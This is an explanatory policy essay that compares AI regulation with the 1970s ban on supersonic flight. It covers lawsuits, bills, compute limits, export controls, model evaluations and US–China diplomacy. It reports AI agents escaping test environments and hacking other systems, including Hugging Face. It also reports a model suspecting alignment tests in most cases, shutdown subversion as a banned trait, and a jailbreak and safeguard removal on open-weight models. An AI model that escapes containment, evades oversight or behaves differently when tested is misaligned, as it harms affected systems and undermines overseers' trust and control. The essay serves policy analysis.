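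California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of losing control of agents in tests, while admitting to investigators that there had been over 80.

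OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. These reports count in its favour, but Bonta uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. A developer might conclude that it is safer to disclose less. However, the higher figure in the complaint suggests that official investigators can learn things that companies do not volunteer.

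Bonta relies partly on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of California's unfair competition law. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Eighty incidents would lead to penalties of $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, but if each of a million misled users counted as a violation, the penalties would reach $5 billion.

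California's complaint is about how OpenAI developed and tested its models, so even if the state wins, OpenAI could probably comply by testing its agents more securely and describing the risks more honestly. California would have much less grounds for complaint against a developer that built a model with the same ability to break into computers but had excellent safeguards.

### Worried people who use AI anyway

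Most Americans are uneasy about the speed of AI development. In late September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, pollsters from the University of Chicago interviewed 2,140 adults. The results appear in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and in Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*:

| Question | Share of adults |
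|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans) |
| The pace is about right | 27% |
| AI is developing too slowly | 8% |
| Keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government | about 80% |
| Promoting technological innovation should be a high priority | about half |
| Approve of President Trump's handling of AI | 31% |
| Trust neither party to handle AI well | 39% |

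The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so a majority clearly thinks AI is moving too fast. It is less clear what these people fear. The poll found about as much support for protecting workers as for keeping AI under human control, and one man told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job as a truck driver. Someone worried about jobs, electricity bills or deepfakes can think AI is developing too fast without having any view on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Respondents also did not have to say what they would give up to slow it down.

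Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Among adults, 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% trust the Republicans more. This leaves room for a movement that draws on both parties, as the one against data centres does. But it also means neither party yet has an obvious electoral reason to make AI safety its main cause.

In Oklahoma City, residents who believed that the country needed a supersonic airliner were much more willing to put up with the booms. If the same is true of AI, its developers have a large advantage over Boeing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, while few of the people under Boeing's planned routes expected to fly supersonic. People who use a chatbot every day at work can see what a strict law might take away.

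However, a person can be satisfied with today's chatbot, see no need for a more capable one, and even oppose it. Many opponents of data centres may value AI but see no reason to have one built next door, just as some people in Oklahoma City supported the aircraft but saw no need for local booms. The billion users make a ban on AI as a whole very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the public would defend any particular capability.

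### Could one accident change everything?

Opinion might shift much faster after a disaster. If investigators could show that an AI agent had shut down hospitals across a country, many people would have felt the harm and would know its cause, and their daily use of chatbots might not reassure them. Nuclear power lost support in this way in Italy after Chernobyl and in Germany after Fukushima.

William Shurcliff started his league against the sonic boom from nothing, but campaigners against dangerous AI could draw on more than 800 groups that already oppose data centres. These groups have members, mailing lists and experience of winning votes. A movement that began over water and electricity bills could take up dangerous AI, much as the campaign against the boom took up ozone and cost, though some local groups, such as ranchers, might prefer to disband once the developer has left.

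Accidents do not always turn people against a technology. Concorde went back into service after the Paris crash once engineers had modified it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI likewise promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The reaction to a worse accident would depend heavily on whether people blamed one company's carelessness or the capability itself. A government that blamed carelessness would probably just demand better safeguards, but one that blamed the capability might give it up, as Germany closed its reactors because of an accident in another country.

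Relying on an accident to change people's minds is also a serious risk, because an engineered disease or an AI system beyond human control might do damage that no later decision could undo. Opponents of the supersonic airliner stopped it before regular booms began, and if they had failed, they could still have grounded the fleet later. Smaller incidents can serve as warnings, but the first ones of 2026 affected few people directly, and the response has come mainly from officials rather than an angry public.

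## Could a law rule out an AI capability?

Officials who want to stop a dangerous AI capability before a disaster need a rule they can enforce. The 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land was easy to enforce because it depended only on the aircraft's speed, and thousands of people would hear a violation. The FAA knew whom to punish because every civil aircraft had a registration and an operator, and the agency already certified aircraft and pilots. It could also wait until after a violation to act, because one illegal flight would probably do little worse than break some windows.

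The FAA now proposes to limit the boom's pressure instead of the aircraft's speed. Pressure is closer to what bothers people but harder to check. Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI. They can limit an input, such as the computing power a developer uses in training, or the abilities a model shows in tests. They can instead limit what people do with the model, or how much harm it may cause.

### Limits on computing power

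Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that has not become law, would also use a computing threshold to decide which models need federal evaluation. A stricter law could forbid training above the threshold.

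A threshold on training computation appeals to regulators because nobody would cross it by accident and few could cross it in secret. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. By a rough calculation, 10,000 chips running at that rate would need 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes.

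But computing power is not tied to danger as firmly as physics ties an aircraft's speed to its sonic boom. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would eventually cover a great deal of harmless research.

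Developers can also get around the limit without waiting. They can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or let a model reason for longer each time someone uses it, which adds computing after training has ended. The limit can also rule out harmless models, such as a huge one that only forecasts the weather.

Some American drafts instead decide which developers to cover by how much they spend or earn. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, used spending on AI research and development, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors. An earlier federal draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A revenue threshold spares small companies, but a new company with rich investors and no customers could build a very capable model and escape the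 rules.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would act on an even earlier input by halting construction of data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. Developers could still train new models in the data centres they already have.

### Limits on what a model can do

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, proposed a more direct ban in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an official summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

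The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would look for dangerous capabilities in frontier models and supervise their removal, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. This bill comes closer than any other American proposal to ruling out a capability rather than a product or a use.

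Its main weakness is the first definition. The best models already match or beat skilled people on many tests of mathematics, science and programming, so a prosecutor could argue that superintelligence is already on sale. Reason magazine made this objection in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. The sponsors presumably mean something far more powerful, but a court would have to decide what counts as "a broad range", which is much more open to dispute than a Mach number.

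The bill also prohibits certain "precursor" traits, which should be easier to test for. One is the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. An evaluator can give a model a long task, order it to stop halfway and see whether it interferes. But a model that is good at breaking into computers may be able to defeat a shutdown command even if it never tries, so a ban on the ability would cover many more models than a ban on the behaviour.

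The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September without releasing its full text. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get. The bill has not become law.

### Limits on uses and harms

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including harmful "social scoring" of people by their behaviour, inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

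These bans resemble the overland ban, since a company can keep its face-matching software as long as it does not use the software in the forbidden way. They work well against harms that require a company to act openly and repeatedly. They are much weaker against a criminal who uses a model once, and none of them makes it illegal to build a model that can find software flaws or help design a biological weapon.

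The Act relies on the duties it sets for the largest models to address those dangers. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as The Next Web explained that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, possibly before the end of the month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

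Those cases may expose a gap in the Act. Some lawyers argue that it exempts research, which would exclude a developer's internal tests. If they are right, the Act starts to apply when a developer puts a model on the market, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage during a test.

A law can also set a threshold of harm. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft, according to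 Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

A harm threshold covers what people care about, but it is harder to test than a pressure limit. The FAA can measure a boom on a test flight without hurting anyone, whereas an AI regulator would have to predict 50 deaths before they happened. Small differences in wording also matter. California's and New York's laws count deaths and damage only if they come from a "single incident", so hundreds of small attacks with the same model might never reach the threshold.

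### The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw frontier models without a new law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models before release and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public, and Mythos, which lacked some of Fable's safeguards against misuse, was available only to a limited group.

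According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. American export law can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that day. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also explains that sorting users by nationality is difficult because many people reach a model through other companies' software, which may send it requests automatically.

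The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. If Anthropic was right, hackers could still get the same help from other models despite the order.

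Two weeks later, Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had made commitments to the government, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July.

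This was much faster than the overland ban, which took the FAA three years from proposal to rule. It was possible because Anthropic kept the weights on computers it controlled and could cut off every user at once. But Anthropic still had the weights afterwards, so the government had suspended a product without removing the capability.

The episode affected other developers too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that developers now need permission in practice, under standards that outsiders cannot read. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same power to favour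 a friendly company or give one political party early access to a model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the result as involuntary preapproval.

Just Security, a legal journal, had argued that the June order could not make licensing mandatory, because that requires a statute and courts would quickly block an attempt without one. Export controls do rest on a statute, but Anthropic complied at once and Commerce relented within three weeks, so the episode did little to settle how much that statute allows.

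### What Congress is considering

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give this power a firmer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, writing about the July version of FRONTIER, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change. His argument is sensible, but verifiers may go easy on companies whose business they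 need. In aviation, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, which would close the gap European lawyers have pointed to. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others. The government could also require human oversight and set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think the government could use these powers to ban fully automated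 AI research.

A limit on the growth of capabilities needs a reliable way to measure them, and by May 2026 METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the strongest models. The delay before the rules apply is another problem. Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. METR estimated in November that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, task length would double five times before most of the Act took effect, a 32-fold increase.

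A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

| Measure | What it stops or would stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Listed uses, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
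| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Sale in the EU of a model the Commission finds too risky | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access by foreign nationals; in practice, all access | Ended on 30 June 2026, but Commerce may reimpose them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building superintelligence or systems with precursor traits | Not law |
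| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Models the government judges dangerous | Revised bill, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Unsafe models, including internal use, and overly fast progress | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A running model, in an emergency | Not law |

Congress has not moved quickly so far. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act, and neither of the other two main bills has a formal Republican sponsor. The new Democratic majority may be more receptive in January, but President Trump could veto whatever it passes.

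### How inspectors could catch a breach

People can hear a sonic boom, but they wouldn't notice an AI model exceeding a legal limit, so regulators would have to look for violations. Limits on computing power are the easiest to enforce. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most advanced AI chips, and a regulator could make sellers report who bought each chip and where it went. Those reports would make it easy to spot anyone who had collected 10,000 chips.

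Such records are useful only if someone follows up on them. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to Megaspeed, a firm accused of diverting them to China. Huang said he had not known of any diversion.

Electricity use is harder to hide. A utility can see a 14-megawatt customer on its meters, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. But the chips draw power whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, and, as Korzekwa notes, different data centres look similar. An inspector would have to go inside and read the records of which jobs ran on which chips. The inspector could also check those records by taking copies of the model saved during training and rerunning a short stretch of the training between two of them. Companies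 would worry about their trade secrets, and a developer might split the training among several sites too small to attract an inspection.

To find out what a model can do, evaluators have to give it dangerous tasks in a safe setting and count how often it succeeds. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the evaluators may have had too little time or chosen poor instructions, or the developer may have trained the model to do badly on those tests.

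The model may also notice that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, gave an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may not cheat on it, and might have the same suspicion during ordinary work. But the suspicion makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests and reduced pollution only during testing.

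Evaluators inside a company could partly avoid this problem by examining what models do in real work, where there is no test to recognise. They might also hear of incidents that companies would rather not publish, as California's investigators did at OpenAI.

### The case for and against relying on such checks

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, considers independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he has heard, and says the law must require them of every company, not only the willing ones. The main practical argument for his position is that only a few companies train frontier models, their sites are too large to hide, and the events of June showed that these companies obey orders. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds growing agreement among states and other countries that developers should write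 and publish safety frameworks. An inspector could check whether a developer follows its framework, but a developer that does may still build a dangerous model.

The AEI, a free-market think tank, opposes government vetting. It expects licensing to slow innovation and protect large companies from new competitors, and would rather let standards develop from the industry's experience. Aviation partly supports this, since engineers learned much of what they know about safe aircraft by investigating crashes, but learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are small enough to recover from.

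The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a more technical doubt in its review of a proposal for mandatory federal testing of AI models before release. Under the proposal, the evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator did not finish in time. The institute concluded that such a rule is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. It also warned about vague terms, noting that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had not settled which incidents count as critical.

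Some people inside the industry also want better tools. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They evidently think such tools are possible, and they probably consider the existing ones inadequate.

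The hardest choice may be whether developers must prove that a model is safe or regulators must prove that it is dangerous. The FAA put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly, and an operator with good instruments could meet it. Nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards will hold. Anthropic said in June that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would therefore in effect impose a general ban. A regulator that waited for proof of danger would have to rely on tests that models can increasingly recognise as tests.

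## Would a ban hold if others can copy the capability?

A regulator can stop only the developers it has authority over. Whenever their other arguments failed, supporters of the Boeing 2707 argued that if Americans did not build a supersonic airliner, Europeans would build one and take the market. Congress stopped the aircraft anyway. Europe and the Soviet Union continued developing theirs, and the United States lost very little.

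### The threat from Concorde

Najeeb Halaby, who ran the FAA, was lobbying for an American supersonic airliner before Concorde existed. He turned down several European offers of a joint project, which helped push Britain and France together, according to *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982). When the two countries announced Concorde in November 1962, Halaby warned President Kennedy that the United States would lose more than 50,000 jobs if it succeeded. He added that the country might come to depend on foreign suppliers for supersonic military aircraft, and that a future president might have to fly in a foreign plane.

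The airlines added to the pressure because they feared each other. Pan American ordered six Concordes the day before Kennedy announced the American programme, though its president later called the order "a sort of an insurance program". The president of TWA said his company "would love to skip the Concorde", but could not wait more than about another 18 months for an American aircraft.

*The Supersonic Transport* compares this to an arms race, in which officials seemed to realise the aircraft was premature but saw no way out of the competition. The French were under similar pressure. In 1966 the CIA reported that they wanted to start production quickly, partly because they worried about the American aircraft.

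Most senior officials who studied Concorde did not consider it much of a threat. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, chaired the president's advisory committee on supersonic transport and told the FAA to report anything it was doing differently because of Concorde. In August 1965 a Pentagon task force under the economist Stephen Enke estimated that, if sonic booms restricted the routes, Concorde would displace about 25 of the 100 or so American aircraft that airlines might buy by 1985.

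One of the panels in Nixon's 1969 review concluded that the foreign threat was not materialising, because Concorde was noisy, had a short range and was expensive to run. Paul Volcker, then a senior Treasury official, agreed that it posed no serious danger to American leadership in aviation. Horwitch thinks the supposed threat nevertheless kept the 2707 programme going through years when any of its other problems might have ended it.

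### Why stopping cost America so little

British Airways and Air France bought only nine Concordes. British Airways paid £164 million for its first five, so at the same price all nine would have cost about £295 million, or $500 million to $700 million at 1970s exchange rates. The US government had already spent about a billion dollars on the Boeing 2707 without building one. An American aircraft might have sold better than Concorde, but Boeing had stopped planning to produce one.

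Copying a supersonic airliner was also very hard. Soviet agents apparently obtained a complete set of Concorde's blueprints, and the Soviet state had a large aircraft industry and did not need to make a profit. Yet its aircraft, the Tu-144, carried passengers for only about seven months. Blueprints show the shape of a part, but not everything workers need to know to make it well. According to Horwitch, no major American official ever seriously considered the Tu-144 a threat to the US aviation industry.

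The United States could also protect its people from foreign supersonic aircraft. The overland ban applied to Concorde as it would have applied to the 2707, so Americans did not hear regular booms over land even though other countries had kept building supersonic airliners. A government has no such control over foreign AI. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second country to break into a hospital's computers in a third.

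### A capability that fits in a file

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive and could be transferred over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours. Whoever receives the file has the finished model, whereas the Soviet engineers who had Concorde's blueprints still had to build an aircraft.

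The recipient needs suitable computers. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory would take about 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Few households own that many, but a small company or a criminal group could rent them. Training such a model from scratch takes thousands of chips.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights deliberately. Other developers try to keep theirs secret, but a spy or a dishonest employee might steal them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody is watching. When AISI tested two leading Chinese models on hacking tasks in 2026, the safeguards barely hindered the testing. One model occasionally refused a task, and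 the testers asked again.

A competitor can also copy abilities without getting the weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale, and by October 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had taken action against it.

Moonshot replies that Kimi K3 improved because of the company's own design innovations. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) defends the company. He notes that Chinese developers released no flagship models for about two months after American companies strengthened their defences, and that critics took this as proof that the Chinese developers had depended on distillation. Then Moonshot released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is decent evidence that Chinese developers can make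 progress on their own, but it does not show how much they rely on American models. Moonshot could have collected answers from those models before the new defences, or found ways around them.

### How far behind are the copies?

To measure the lag, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's overall test score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime. Other estimates are longer:

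| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score, best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity score, best open-weight model (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

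The last estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It is probably more relevant to dangerous capabilities than an overall score, but it predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. That release may not have changed the gap much, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks.

Overall scores may make open-weight models look less far behind than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions and found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on questions the testers had kept private. Some developers may have trained their models on the public questions, on purpose or by accident. Raschka adds that leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

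There is no clear sign that the lag between closed and open-weight models is disappearing. AISI puts it at 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But AISI warns that open-weight models might not soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Open-weight models are already good enough to do damage. When a software company publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then attack people who have not yet installed it. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. The model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

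### What if only the leading companies stopped?

Suppose the companies with the best closed models stopped training better ones today but kept selling those they had. Open-weight developers are three to six months behind, so they would match today's best models in that time. They would then have to decide whether to go further. The table shows how many months they would need to reach the level the leading companies would otherwise have reached a year from now.

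| Speed of open-weight developers once they match today's best models | If they start 3 months behind | If they start 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the leaders would have gone | 15 months | 18 months |
| Half as fast | 27 months | 30 months |
| A quarter as fast | 51 months | 54 months |

In the first row, the halt delays the new capability by only three to six months. It does not delay the open-weight version, because open-weight developers would have reached that level after 15 to 18 months anyway.

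A ban might even leave defenders worse off. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before attackers have anything as good. If the leaders stopped and the others did not slow down, defenders and attackers would get the next dangerous capability at the same time.

The halt is much more valuable in the other two rows, and there are good reasons to expect open-weight developers to slow down somewhat. They could no longer distil a better model, since there would be none. They would not know which expensive experiments would work, and they have fewer chips to run them on. They would also be under less pressure to hurry. In 1970, Britain and France were considering a larger second version of Concorde, comparable to the American design. Congress then stopped the 2707, and they never built the larger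 Concorde. High costs and poor sales are enough to explain that decision, but the two countries also no longer had an American competitor to beat.

Some developers might speed up instead. Investors, customers and researchers who wanted better models would have to go elsewhere, giving a company that had always been behind a chance to lead. Such a company might keep its weights secret, so the next capability could arrive sooner than the lag of open-weight models would suggest.

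Chinese developers have also shown some caution. Z.ai temporarily held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, citing safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly done this before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). But a few months later, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

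### Who has the chips?

Although a model's weights are easy to copy, the chips needed to train the next model are not. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A US law could cover most of it, and an agreement between the two countries could cover more than 80%. TSMC prints the most advanced chips with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

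New chips also matter more than old ones. The computing power that companies add each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If that continued, the world's total would double at about the same rate, and if a country could get no new chips, its share would halve about every nine months. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that China is more exposed than the United States to a break in the chip supply.

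The US government already uses this advantage. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy with a licence. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips, and that it was probably "many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was defending the policy, so he had reason to be optimistic. If the restrictions lead China to build a complete chip industry, the United States will eventually lose this advantage.

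Smuggling already weakens controls on chip exports to China. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At around $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100, that would be 100,000 chips. In about a month, 10,000 of them could complete a training run large enough to reach the EU's threshold for "systemic risk".

Controlling chips can therefore slow the development of new capabilities but can do little about existing ones. Kimi K3 fits on 35 chips, far too few for any government to find reliably, and many people who want to misuse a model already have access to that many.

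### Could the United States and China stop together?

Enke explored a mutual slowdown in the supersonic race too. In January 1966 he flew to Paris and London, officially to discuss economics and sonic boom research, but really to explore what he called "time phasing", in which both sides would slow their programmes in proportion. He found the British gloomy about Concorde and thought the moment was right. Someone leaked his discussions to the British press, and the dismayed FAA began a fresh campaign to show how well Concorde was doing. Enke's idea came to nothing, although both sides expected to lose money and each could easily see what the other was building.

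The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a much more ambitious plan in November 2025. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit AI training. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it at a monitored site.

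Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so nobody could quickly break the main limit using a group of chips too small to register. But if the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a run of 10^24 operations five years from now will achieve what takes about 180 times as many today. MIRI would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few researchers can work out a better method on a whiteboard, without any chips for inspectors to count.

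People can also improve weights that are already public. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from the same base model as Kimi K3, mainly by doing more post-training, the training that follows the first and largest run. MIRI's draft also limits post-training, to 10^23 operations. But every strong open-weight model released before a treaty takes effect gives anyone who wants to evade the treaty a better starting point.

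The two governments are a long way from any such treaty. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They did set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe it in nearly the same words.

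In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). They are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An incident channel could help the two countries avoid mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but neither government has offered to slow down.

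Bessent gave the American objection after the Shenzhen meeting, arguing that American developers must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Halaby made a similar argument about Concorde, and today's competitor is far more capable. AISI's idea of preparation time also partly supports Bessent's argument. But a lead protects people only if defenders use it, and American companies have to keep creating new dangerous capabilities to maintain it, which then reach open-weight models within months.

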